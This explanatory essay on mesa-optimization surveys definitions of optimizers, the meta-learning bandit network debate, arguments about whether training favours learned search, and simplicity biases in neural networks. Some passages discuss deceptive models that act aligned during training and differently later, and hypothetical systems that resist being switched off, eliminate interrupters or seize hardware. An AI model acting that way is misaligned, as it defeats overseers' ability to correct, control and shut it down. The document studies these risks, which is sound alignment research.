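However, the experimenters needed a behavioral test to sort the rats before they could tell what the brain regions were for. Mikulik's wording is consistent with this, since he described the processes as ones that "resemble the role played by goals in the intentional stance picture". His other point, about experience, doesn't obviously apply to neural networks, because nobody can introspect on a network's behalf, and a network's description of its own goals is itself behavior to be explained.

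In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik had already preferred looking inside systems to inferring their objectives from their decisions, because he found it more explanatory. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a March 2021 post written at MIRI with Hubinger's guidance, pursued both approaches and looked for connections between a behavioral notion of goal-directedness and a mechanistic one. The behavioral notion was roughly the use of the intentional stance to predict what a system does, while the mechanistic notion concerned how an agent represents and uses its goal.

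The participant who had proposed the redefinition agreed that researchers would eventually want a model of how goals work inside the systems that might generalize badly, but thought it was better to work abstractly until such systems existed. This was reasonable advice for the networks of 2019, but working abstractly has limits. Researchers who take the intentional stance can find that an agent heads for red boxes, and careful tests can show that it will go around a sheet of glass to reach one. To change the goal without retraining the agent, they also need to know where in the network it is, or whether it is in any one place.

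## Optimization defined without internal search

The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer assumes that optimizing means searching. Demski, Skalse and Flint each questioned this assumption and proposed another definition of an optimizer. In August 2020 their readers argued over a trained network that kept improving at a gambling game after training had stopped.

### Solvers and missiles

A program that plans delivery routes is a selection process, in the terms of Demski's *Selection vs Control*. It can generate a thousand routes, score them all and keep the best. Trying a route uses only computing time, because no van moves, and doesn't change how good the next route is. A heat-seeking missile is a control process. It flies a single path, each turn affects which paths are still possible, and it gets full feedback only when it is too late to change course.

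Optimization is much easier to measure in a selection process than in the missile. If the planner returns the best of 1,024 random routes, it has done ten bits of optimization. To calculate the same figure for the missile, an observer must first decide which other flights it could have made, and the answer depends on whether these include every path the fins allow or only the most likely ones. The observer must also infer the missile's objective if it isn't written down anywhere.

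Hubinger and colleagues covered only selection because their definition depends on internal structure. Selection can be defined by what happens inside the process, whereas control is mostly defined by its results. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but thought the restriction to selection "isn't obviously right" because it also excludes things like plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

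A thermostat is not an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because it never considers several actions and rates them. It stores a target temperature, compares it with a sensor reading, and turns the heating on or off. Yet its objective is easy to separate from the rest of the device, since anyone can turn the dial from 20 degrees to 25 and the same machinery will heat to the new target. Demski imagined a more sophisticated example, a guided missile that would reason about an explicit objective without doing any search, using a simple model of where its target is heading and a formula for intercepting it.

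A chess program involves both control and selection. Playing each game well, with no chance to take back a move, is a control problem, and the program solves it by selection, comparing many possible moves before making one. Demski thought that putting a search inside a controller was the best way known to make it very powerful, which supports Hubinger and his co-authors. But he also thought that systems start to seem like agents before that point.

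The two kinds of process can be nested further. Gradient descent selects a network, the network may control a robot, and the robot's controller may contain a search. Even a good search algorithm faces a control problem, because it must decide which option to evaluate next and can't recover the computation spent on a bad one.

A controller that searches internally searches its model of the world, so the search can only be as good as that model. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* makes a similar point about picking a rock out of a pile by its mass. One method is to compare the rocks directly on a balance. Another is to weigh each rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet, which can go wrong if the scale drifts, the data are corrupted or somebody matches the result to the wrong rock. Many feedback controllers work well even with a slightly wrong model of the system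 they control. A thermostat will warm a room without any estimate of how fast the room loses heat, but a planner that schedules the heating in advance needs a good estimate.

### A solver that resists being switched off

Skalse's *Two Senses of Optimizer* distinguishes solving an optimization problem from pushing one's surroundings in a particular direction. His main example of the first is a solver for linear programs, which are problems like working out how many tables and chairs a workshop should make from limited wood and labor to earn the most money. For that problem, the solver returns two numbers. If somebody connected its output to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect the robot to do anything in particular.

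Skalse's example of the second sense without the first is a simple reinforcement learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Over time the agent learns to steer its environment reliably toward reward, but he did not count any of its internal processes as an optimization algorithm.

Skalse then compared a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that also solves linear programs but tries to stop people from turning it off while it does so. The first might well be the better solver, so solving power doesn't account for the difference between them. He was objecting to a passage in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about software that gets so good at managing its own search that it plans to acquire more computing resources and eliminate people who might interrupt it. Skalse thought the passage didn't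 explain how a strong solver would become a system that acts on the world.

One reader replied that every solver is a physical machine, so the first kind of optimizer is always the second kind too. Skalse thought this view was misleading in many cases. Another commenter supported him with a good argument that running a program always changes the world somehow, but if all its feedback comes from inside the computer, it optimizes only states inside the computer. The same commenter still thought that a solver searching for whatever subprogram will finish fastest might choose one that breaks into a bank account and orders more hardware to run on. Skalse answered that this depends on the design, since the optimizing part may have no access to the rest of the system's information about the world.

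The opinion drafted for the Alignment Newsletter suggested that the difference lies in whether the optimizer has knowledge of its environment. If somebody described how the world works in a logical formula and asked a powerful enough solver for actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like the second kind. A reader asked about a solver that finds such a plan but does not carry it out, and the reply was that this felt more like the first kind. A program's category therefore seems to depend partly on whether its plan is carried out.

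The 2019 definition describes the first sense, although the worry behind it is about the second. Skalse noted that he and his co-authors knew of the difference when they wrote the paper. One commenter on his post defended keeping the first sense at the center, arguing that every search has an objective and so could cause trouble if misaligned. The commenter also argued that, as training continues, gradient descent can turn a solver into something that acts on the world.

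### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so Flint does not ask which part does the optimizing.

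His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program runs, the next step lowers it to 2.916 and later steps return it to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

The basin is smaller than Flint's account suggests, though. He wrote that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent. With the step size in his code, changing x to −1 makes it converge to −1.414 instead, and changing it to 30 makes it jump to about −78 and then move further away with every step. The definition still holds, since Flint says elsewhere that every basin has an edge.

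| System | After a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | The estimate returns to 1.414 | Yes |
| Builders with a blueprint and supplies | They put back walls that somebody removed overnight | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | It rolls back to the bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Tree | It regrows lost branches, or even its trunk | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | They come to rest somewhere else | No |
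| Satellite | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Bottle with a cap | Water that gets outside stays outside | No |

Flint's definition also excludes a network that identifies faces in pictures. It excludes the bottle cap without any rule about internal structure, which removes one reason for requiring search. The tree meets the definition even though it has no apparent search, no stored score and no separate part that does the optimizing.

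The ball is harder to accept as an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring, because people are interested in optimization when it is unusual or impressive, and most attempted definitions end up including anything that settles into a stable state. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier across the slope will stop the ball, but a capable robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The valley with the robot is therefore a more robust optimizing system than the valley alone.

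The robot also makes the system easier to redirect. A tiny change to the robot's memory, such as flipping a sign in the right calculation, could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Nobody can redirect the valley that way without the robot, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean changing the DNA in all of its cells. Flint calls this ease of redirection retargetability. It is close to what a separable objective would offer researchers, but systems can have it to different degrees, and it does not depend on finding a search.

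A later reviewer of Demski's post proposed that internal search is a special case of Flint's optimization. Another commenter disagreed because a search may rely on a wrong model. For example, a route planner with an outdated map may never get a van to its destination. The reviewer answered that the search still pushes the program's own memory toward a solution. That is right, but it makes the planner an optimizing system only with respect to its memory, not the van's location, which is what its users care about.

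Shah thought Flint's definition was significantly better than earlier attempts. Its emphasis on robustness deals directly with new circumstances, which he already considered central to goal-directedness. He also liked being able to describe a system by what it reliably brings about, without assuming that the AI has a built-in target, and this made a mesa-objective less central.

Shah acknowledged that the framework leaves out motivation, so he could not use it to express whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. He also tried defining an optimizing AI as a program that makes its surroundings into an optimizing system for some interesting task. He noticed that accounting software would qualify, because a person using it reliably ends up with correct accounts, even though the person does much of the correcting. To exclude the software, he suggested requiring that the system also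 withstand changes in what the person does.

### A network that learns with its weights frozen

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had trained the network for *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). It was recurrent, so its internal activity at one step could influence its activity at the next, and it received its previous action and reward as inputs. One of its tasks was a two-armed bandit, a game with two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The probabilities changed between episodes, so the network could not just learn that the left lever was better.

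During training, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many episodes. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. It tried both levers before settling on the one that paid more often. Because its weights were fixed, it could store what it learned about the new levers only in its activity. On another task, its choices looked like those of a learner that uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, even though the algorithm that trained it used no such model.

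Adam Scholl brought the result to the alignment forums in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms*, dated 12 August 2020 in LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* index. Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of the paper, thought a second learning algorithm would reliably emerge in a system with memory trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl read this as a case of mesa-optimization because one learning algorithm had produced another inside the network.

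Shah was unimpressed, arguing that a player has to use the levers' past payouts to play a bandit well, just as a network playing the video game Pong has to use the ball's position. He thought people called the first "learning" only because researchers had long studied bandits and named the solutions learning algorithms. He considered the paper "~zero evidence" for mesa-optimization if the term meant that a network's weights encoded a search.

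A simple rule supports his point. Suppose one lever pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a player starts with either at random, stays with a lever after it pays and switches after it doesn't. The player wins 50% of the time on the first pull. On the second pull, the player has a 90% chance of being on the better lever, which raises the success rate to 82%, where it stays. Performance improves even though the rule doesn't change and the player remembers only the last pull. A better player could get closer to 90%, still without search, by counting wins and losses for each lever.

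The evidence from the other task is also weaker than it sounds. In that task, each choice usually leads to one particular state and occasionally to another, and the two states differ in how often they give a reward. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, a learner with a model will tend to switch, because the other choice leads more reliably to the state that gave the reward. But a network could produce the same pattern with a rule such as "switch after an unusual transition that led to a reward", so the choices alone do not show that it simulated anything.

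Hubinger agreed with Shah's explanation and thought it matched his own argument that training updates a network only after it has acted. Shah had not understood what Hubinger meant by a task that "requires learning", but accepted that they were saying the same thing. Both found the result unsurprising, although Hubinger had long thought that language modeling had everything needed to produce mesa-optimizers.

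A commenter argued that inner learning should be expected because a learner that handles only a narrow class of problems can be much faster than a general one. OpenAI's robotic hand, Dactyl, used a recurrent network that could adapt to many variations of the hand in very few tries, probably several orders of magnitude faster than the algorithm that had trained it. The training algorithm would also have worked on Dota 2, but the network would not.

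### Mesa-controllers

Demski's *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*, published six days after Scholl's post, applied his older distinction to the result. The bandit network showed no sign of searching, so he suggested it might be a mesa-controller, a trained system that steers toward something without comparing plans. He had already classed bandits as control problems in 2019, because the player can't try an option without receiving its payout, good or bad.

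Demski at first thought mesa-controllers sounded less worrying than mesa-searchers because they don't plan strategically using a model of the world. But he thought a controller that had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm would be more worrying than "a thermostat-like bag of heuristics", since it could adapt to new situations and produce clever behavior that nobody had trained. One reader objected that most training algorithms looked like a thermostat placed on top of a model, and thought Demski was "underestimating deep thermostats".

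Demski did not think there was a sharp line between knowing a task and learning one. He imagined a system that predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts two days. After one wet day it predicts another, which is just knowledge of the climate. If wet spells vary in length, and longer ones are more likely to continue, its forecasts of rain improve with each wet day. If the patterns keep changing, it may eventually be easier for training to produce a general way of adapting than to store every pattern. The large language model GPT-3, which picked up tasks from examples in its prompt, raised the same problem. It might have been learning arithmetic from those examples, or only recognizing that the user wanted arithmetic, which it already knew.

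He thought the difference mattered for safety because training data tightly constrains a system that only recognizes familiar tasks, but constrains one that learns new tasks less. Shah found this reasonable, but they disagreed about how much the episode should change anyone's mind. Demski first called the result significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common. He later reduced this to a little evidence, admitting that he had not read the paper and should have expected something as modest as a bandit. Even so, thinking it through had made him expect inner alignment problems much more than before. Shah did not understand how anyone could have thought otherwise, since he considered it obvious that a system intelligent enough to matter would learn while running.

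Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions, which give different verdicts on the same network.

| Definition | What has to be true | The bandit network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | It compares candidates under a stored objective | Unproven, and the task doesn't require it |
| Demski's control | It steers well when every action counts | Yes |
| Skalse's first sense | It runs an optimization algorithm | Unproven |
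| Skalse's second sense | It pushes its environment in a consistent direction | Yes, within the game |
| Flint | The network and levers together reach a target despite disturbance | Yes, for some disturbances |
| Shah's loose sense | It learns or reasons while running | Yes |

Under Flint's definition, a player who switches levers after every loss is a more robust optimizing system than one who keeps counts, if the disturbance is somebody swapping the levers halfway through an episode. The first player recovers almost at once, while the second, having seen one lever pay 36 times out of 40, will need about 40 more pulls before that lever's record falls to 50%. The counting player still wins more when nobody interferes, so whether robustness or skill matters more depends on the disturbances a system will actually meet.

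The definitions that don't require search are useful to experimenters because they apply to behavior. For the same reason, they can't settle Shah's dispute with the 2019 paper, which was about what the network does internally. Researchers who study the internals of networks have kept the stricter definition. In slides about a network they call "a mesa-optimizer model organism", Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to an evaluation criterion. When a rule or a running count would be enough, whether training produces search instead depends partly on which is simpler.

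## Whether a learned search is simpler than the policy it replaces

Hubinger and colleagues had another reason to expect learned search, one that could apply even to a task that never varies. Writing out a good move for every chess position would take an astronomical amount of space, but a program that searches for good moves can be quite short. If training favors compact policies, it may favor search for that reason alone. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this argument. They object to its central comparison because a table of moves is not the only alternative to a search.

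### The compression argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among policies that perform equally well, training favors the simpler ones.
2. On some tasks, good behavior is very complex if somebody writes it out in full.
3. A search procedure and an objective are short, and together they can produce that behavior.
4. Training on those tasks will therefore tend to favor a policy that searches.

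"Simple" here means having a short description, measured by the number of bits in the shortest program that implements the policy (its Kolmogorov complexity). A mesa-optimizer can be much shorter than a written-out version of its behavior, because it stores a way of finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. If it can also work out at run time which features of its surroundings matter, it needs to store less information about them.

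Hubinger and colleagues expected the saving to be greatest on tasks where the details vary a lot but one general strategy always works. Their examples were chess, Go and shogi, where a tree search guided by heuristics plays well from any position. They did not expect compression to help a classifier trained on random noise. A thousand random yes-or-no labels will almost always take about a thousand bits to store, because they contain no pattern for a shorter program to use.

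### One maze, three programs

In the paper's simplest example, a network receives a single maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. It could store every turn, or it could contain a general method for finding a path through any maze. If the general method is shorter and the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on that one maze might produce a program that solves all mazes.

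As an invented example, suppose that each junction on the route offers two ways forward, so storing the correct one takes one bit, and that a general solver takes 2,000 bits. Storing the turns for a route with 500 junctions takes 500 bits, far fewer than the solver. The solver is shorter only if the route has more than 2,000 junctions.

The solver is also slower. Suppose the route has 3,000 junctions and the maze has 100,000 squares of corridor. Reading out the stored route takes 3,000 operations, one per junction. A solver that explores outward from the start may have to visit every square, check the squares next to it and record where it has been. At 20 operations per square, that takes up to 2 million operations.

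A person in a hedge maze might use neither method and instead keep one hand on the left wall. In a maze without loops, a person following this rule always reaches the exit and walks each corridor at most twice, which takes at most about 200,000 steps here. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits to write down and four operations per step.

| Program | Length in bits | Operations | Length plus 1 bit per 1,000 operations |
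|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,003 |
| General solver | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Left-hand rule | 100 | 800,000 | 900 |

The solver is shorter than the stored route, as the paper argues. The last column adds a small penalty for running time, which is enough to rank the solver below the stored route. The left-hand rule is both shorter and faster than the solver, so it ranks above the solver however length and time are weighted. The rule is a heuristic that checks which ways are open and turns accordingly, without comparing or scoring plans.

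The left-hand rule produces a path that includes every dead end entered along the way, and in a maze with loops it can lead around in circles forever. If the task required the shortest path, the rule would fail and the solver might be the best of the three. But that would be because no short heuristic could do the task, which the paper's comparison with a memorized route doesn't show.

In tic-tac-toe, minimax is much shorter than a table of moves with thousands of rows, but so is a list of half a dozen rules. Showing that a preference for short policies favors search would require comparing the search with the shortest set of heuristics that performs as well. For a task as hard as running a company, nobody knows how long the search or the heuristics would be.

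### What a searcher has to know

In the maze example, the solver doesn't need to store the map because the map is part of the input. If the input didn't include the map, the solver would have to store it. A map that shows where both branches lead at every junction would take more bits than the route, so the solver would no longer be simpler than a stored route.

Outside games and puzzles, a searcher usually has to carry much of its map with it. In 2019 a commenter had already objected to the authors' toy model of varied tasks on the ground that a practical searcher must encode what training has discovered about its domain. The objection applies to length as well, and it targets the premise that a search and an objective are short. Call the length of the search procedure S, the length of the knowledge it needs to predict and judge outcomes K, and the length of a set of heuristics that choose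 actions directly H. The search is shorter only if

S + K < H

Suppose S is 2,000 bits, K is 50,000 and H is 40,000. The search procedure is short, but the whole program is 52,000 bits, which is still longer than the heuristics. Similarly, AlphaZero's tree search is a short piece of code, and nearly everything else it needs to play well is in a learned network with millions of parameters.

However, a network may need the same knowledge for other reasons. A language model has to predict what people will write about the world, so it may store much of K whether or not it ever searches. A search would then add little more than S to the network's complexity, and would make the network simpler overall if it replaced a large number of heuristics. The objection therefore weakens the compression argument more for a network with a narrow job than for one that has already learned a great deal about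 the world.

### Penalties on time

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that pressure toward fast policies would work against search. If training penalizes running time, it will tend to prepare heuristics in advance instead of leaving the network to optimize when it runs. An ordinary network has a built-in time limit because it has to produce its output after a fixed number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length, by contrast, to make mesa-optimizers more likely.

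The paper also notes that evolution, unlike gradient descent, shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA. The human genome contains roughly 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify each connection separately. The paper calls this an information funnel and suggests that the resulting pressure toward compression might favor mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every parameter directly. Humans are therefore weaker evidence for learned search in neural networks than they might seem, at least as far as compression is concerned.

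### The conjecture about minimal circuits

The contrast between length and time led the authors to a conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates, wired together without loops, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The intuition is that a minimal circuit has no room for unnecessary work. If a search keeps arriving at answers that could be wired in directly, a smaller circuit would leave out the search.

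Researchers cared about this because of deception, in which a model behaves well during training so that training will keep it, then behaves differently later. Paul Christiano had argued that selecting the simplest program could produce deceptive models, since there are many short, powerful optimizers with simple objectives, most of them unintended. But a deceptive model has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, which a well-aligned model does not need to do. Christiano left open whether selecting the fastest program would therefore rule out deception.

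Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), written with Christiano's guidance, that choosing the smallest circuit for a set of tasks would not rule out deception. Given enough tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", the smallest circuit that handles them all might be one that trains a model on whatever data it receives and then runs that model. A fast method of finding a model won't necessarily find one that runs fast, so on one of the tasks the circuit might find and run a deceptive model.

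Hubinger then combined the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit for the collection is also the smallest for the combined task. That circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs. The penalty on computation applies to the outer circuit but not to the models it finds.

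One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would do any learning when it could contain the finished policies. People use machine learning for image recognition because they cannot write the program themselves, but a hand-written program would be faster if they could find one. The commenter was probably Shah, since the same thread contains a draft summary and opinion in the format of the Alignment Newsletter. The opinion suggested a program that uses nested "if" statements to identify the task and then runs the best policy for it.

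Hubinger replied that a huge table would be a very large circuit and would also be slow for some sets of tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would not be fastest on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the fastest program to consist of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. The commenter saw learning as something one does before knowing enough to write those heuristics down.

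Neither side proved anything about the original conjecture. Hubinger's argument assumes that the smallest circuit for some collection of tasks searches for a good model. Such a circuit is already effectively a mesa-optimizer, so the assumption alone would make the conjecture false, whether or not the circuit is deceptive. Without the assumption, the argument fails. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no special property of deception, so the same construction would work for any other behavior that a minimal circuit shows on one of the tasks.

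The one-player hashing game is probably a counterexample to the conjecture, because nobody knows a way to win it reliably without search. The smallest circuit that plays well would presumably search too, though proving that no smaller one exists would be very hard. The conjecture is therefore implausible as a claim about every problem, but minimal circuits may still rely on heuristics wherever a task has regularities to exploit. Hubinger concluded that penalizing time might be part of a solution to inner alignment but could not be all of it.

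### A fixed budget of computation

Gradient descent selects for neither minimal circuits nor the shortest program. A network has the same number of parameters whatever it has learned, and an ordinary network performs about the same amount of computation each time it runs. The 2019 paper called it plausible that selecting for the shortest source code would produce an optimizer, but "less clear" that realistic training would. In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov based a fuller objection on this difference in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*.

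Vendrov thought the compression argument appeals to people because of how they write programs. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers prefer short programs, and the shortest is often some kind of search. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. The program is tiny, but it needs 3,628,800 shuffles on average to sort ten different items, because they have that many possible orders.

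Deep learning faces a different problem, which is to find the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. In Vendrov's illustration, training adjusts a computation limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Finishing early or leaving memory unused has no benefit, but any computation used to compare options is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov expected the result to be something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or a kind of program people have no good intuitions about.

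With this budget, a search that advances through the maze one square per step would get only 50 squares from the start before the network had to give its output. The left-hand rule would get no further. A network this shallow would need to store the route or find a method that handles large parts of the maze at once, and the lengths of the solver and the rule are little help in predicting which it would learn.

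Vendrov denied the premise that training favors short descriptions strongly enough to matter. In a later report on AI systems that scheme against their developers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise complained that discussions of this subject are "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is and how training selects for it. He noted that Hubinger uses simplicity to mean the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. This measure is definite, but Vendrov doubted that gradient descent responds to it.

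Vendrov allowed several exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have so few regularities that heuristics have no advantage, in which case even a weak preference for simplicity could favor search. Future training methods might also have a bottleneck like the genome, for instance if many computers trained one network over slow connections. His argument also concerned only search, so even if he was right, training might produce a network with an explicit goal but no search, like an elaborate thermostat with a stored target.

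One reader objected that search seems central to what humans can do, and asked what an equally capable algorithm without search would look like. Vendrov gave the example of AlphaStar, which he said was superhuman in a complex game and very likely did not compare many possibilities before acting. AlphaStar had in fact reached the top rank of human players, which is slightly short of superhuman. Vendrov attributed human success mainly to language and imitation, which allow people to accumulate knowledge over generations. The reader reasonably replied that search could still be important even if culture is too.

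### Search with little enumeration

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), defined general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, however it arrives at the plan. He answered that critics were picturing the wrong kind of search, "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. He agreed that this is usually inefficient.

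His example is somebody planning a trip to the grocery store. Their calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot first. There are a dozen stores around, so they can pick one later, near wherever they will be. Then they remember the frozen food and choose a slot just before going home. With 40 possible slots and 12 stores, somebody who settles the time first and the store afterward considers at most 52 things, instead of imagining and ranking 480 complete trips.

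The shopper gets this efficiency by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving what is left and using the answer as a guide. Route-finding programs can do the same. If the roads are ignored, the shortest path is a straight line, and a standard algorithm called A\* uses the straight-line distance to decide where to look next. For a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, San Francisco is about 380 miles from Los Angeles by road and 680 miles from Seattle in a straight line, a total of 1,060. Las Vegas is only 270 miles from Los Angeles but about 870 from Seattle, a total of 1,140. The algorithm therefore explores onward from San Francisco first. It still ranks candidates, but the candidates are partial routes, and it can ignore most of the map.

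Relaxation works on many kinds of problem, so a network that learned it would not have to store a separate heuristic for each one. Wentworth also observed that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should start with their calendar whether they are planning a vacation, a workout or a trip to the movies.

This is the best answer to the objection about domain knowledge, because many goals can use the same search procedure and the same knowledge of the environment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has to achieve 50 goals. Heuristics take 1,000 bits for each goal, or 50,000 in total. A searcher takes 2,000 bits for its procedure, 10,000 for its knowledge of the environment and 20 to specify each goal, or 13,000 in total. With only one goal, the heuristics take 1,000 bits and the searcher takes 12,020.

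Wentworth argued that search creates many goals even in a network trained on one task, because solving a problem involves solving smaller ones. To plan a route to Seattle, for example, the system may first need a route to Sacramento, which it can find by running the same procedure with a different destination. He thought this favored a searcher that accepts any goal over one with its goal built in.

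Vendrov and Wentworth also used the word "search" differently. Vendrov pointed out that people working on a hard problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which he would not call very search-like. He also found it strange to apply the word to Gauss-Jordan elimination, a fixed procedure for solving systems of linear equations without considering any wrong answers, although Wentworth's description appeared to include it. Wentworth thought the sense that matters for mesa-optimization is general problem-solving. By November, *Searching for Search* had concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond the familiar examples.

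Wentworth's version drops much of the 2019 definition's requirements for comparing candidates, but it keeps the explicit objective because the process needs a goal as input. He thought there was a relatively high chance that trained systems would contain a reusable search module of this kind, which comes close to the "two clean parts" that Shah had doubted. But the rest of the network could give the module different goals in different situations, much as Barnett's switch-case agent calls a route planner. Wentworth's argument therefore supports the claim that a system has a separable place for a goal better than the claim that a single mesa-objective governs everything the system does.

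In the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were "a strong argument" for expecting something like A\* inside trained networks, despite the computation it uses. He accepted the point about smaller problems only for recurrent networks, since a transformer passes information through its layers just once for each word it produces. That restriction is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can read their earlier steps and continue from them.

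Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. Wentworth had defended it by counting parameters instead of lines of code. If a policy depends on fewer parameters, the others can take any values, so more settings of the network implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. For example, in an imaginary network of 1,500 on-off switches, a policy that fixes 1,000 of them has 2⁵⁰⁰ settings. A policy that fixes only 900 has 2⁶⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰ times as many.

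Vendrov replied that if this were right, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he wrote, they managed about a factor of two before performance dropped dramatically. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought that a network with half its directions free would already be a strong case of the effect. He also doubted that this freedom would always mean that one could delete parameters. If a network's behavior depends only on the product of two parameters, for example, doubling the first and halving the second changes nothing, but setting either to zero ruins the result.

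Vendrov believed that standard training, which penalizes large parameter values, selects for small values rather than short descriptions. Bushnaq had some mathematics hinting that the two might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov answered that if they exerted roughly the same pressure, that was "definitely a crux" for him.

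## What kind of simplicity neural network training favors

Vendrov and Bushnaq left open whether penalizing large parameter values also favors short descriptions. The compression argument predicts that networks will learn search because search programs are short, so it depends on training having some bias toward short descriptions. Researchers have measured several biases in how neural networks learn, but most of these measurements concern other kinds of simplicity.

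### Four meanings of "simple"

Suppose ten of twenty switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of those ten are up. Computer scientists call a function like this a parity. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten switches from twenty, so about 18 bits are enough to specify which ones matter, and a line of code can then compute the lamp's state. A table listing the lamp's state for every arrangement of the switches would take 1,048,576 bits.

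The description is short, but the function is not smooth. A smooth function mostly gives similar outputs for similar inputs, while flipping any one of the ten switches always turns the lamp on or off. Researchers call smooth functions "low-frequency" because their output changes slowly across the inputs, like a long wave.

| Meaning of "simple" | What it measures | The lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Length of the shortest program for the function | Simple |
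| Smoothness, or low frequency | How little the output changes when the input changes slightly | Complex |
| Large parameter volume | Share of a network's possible settings that compute the function | Depends on the network |
| Little computation | Number of operations needed | Simple, since nine operations can combine ten switches |

In the same 2023 report where he complained of vagueness, Carlsmith distinguished Hubinger's measure, the length of the rewritten code, from the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He preferred to work with parameters because training actually has to allocate them, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other things that improve the score.

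He also warned against using "simpler" to mean just "more likely". If there is a murderer in town, "the murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but knowing this doesn't help us work out which hypotheses are likely in the first place. Using parameter volume to define simplicity can lead to the same mistake. If a function counts as simple because many parameter settings compute it, then random settings favor simple functions by definition. The claim is informative only if somebody measures simplicity in another way.

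### Random networks and trained ones

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a network random parameters up to 10 billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

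If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the curve they fitted to their counts puts the most common function at about 1% of all samples. Extending that curve, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a standard compression method, which shortens strings with repeated patterns. All the common functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical formula and how sensitive its output was to changes in the input.

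These networks were untrained. In 2020, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues examined whether training preserves the bias in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, a paper co-written by Joar Skalse, who had helped write the 2019 paper on learned optimization. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a small batch of examples at each step. In their main experiment, a network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times, each time from a new random start and until it classified 10,000 training images perfectly, and then recorded how it labeled 100 new images.

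There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The researchers compared the labelings that trained networks produced with those expected from picking parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training images. Picking parameters this way was infeasible, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The 913 labelings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample. Gradient descent therefore seems to find each function with a probability roughly proportional to the volume of parameter settings that produce it, at least for small networks on this kind of task.

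That supports Wentworth's version of the compression argument, which relied on volume. But the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the bias toward simple functions must be strong just to offset how many complex ones there are. For example, there are about a thousand times as many 30-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If each 30-bit function is a thousand times less likely than each 20-bit one, the network is about equally likely to learn a function of either complexity.

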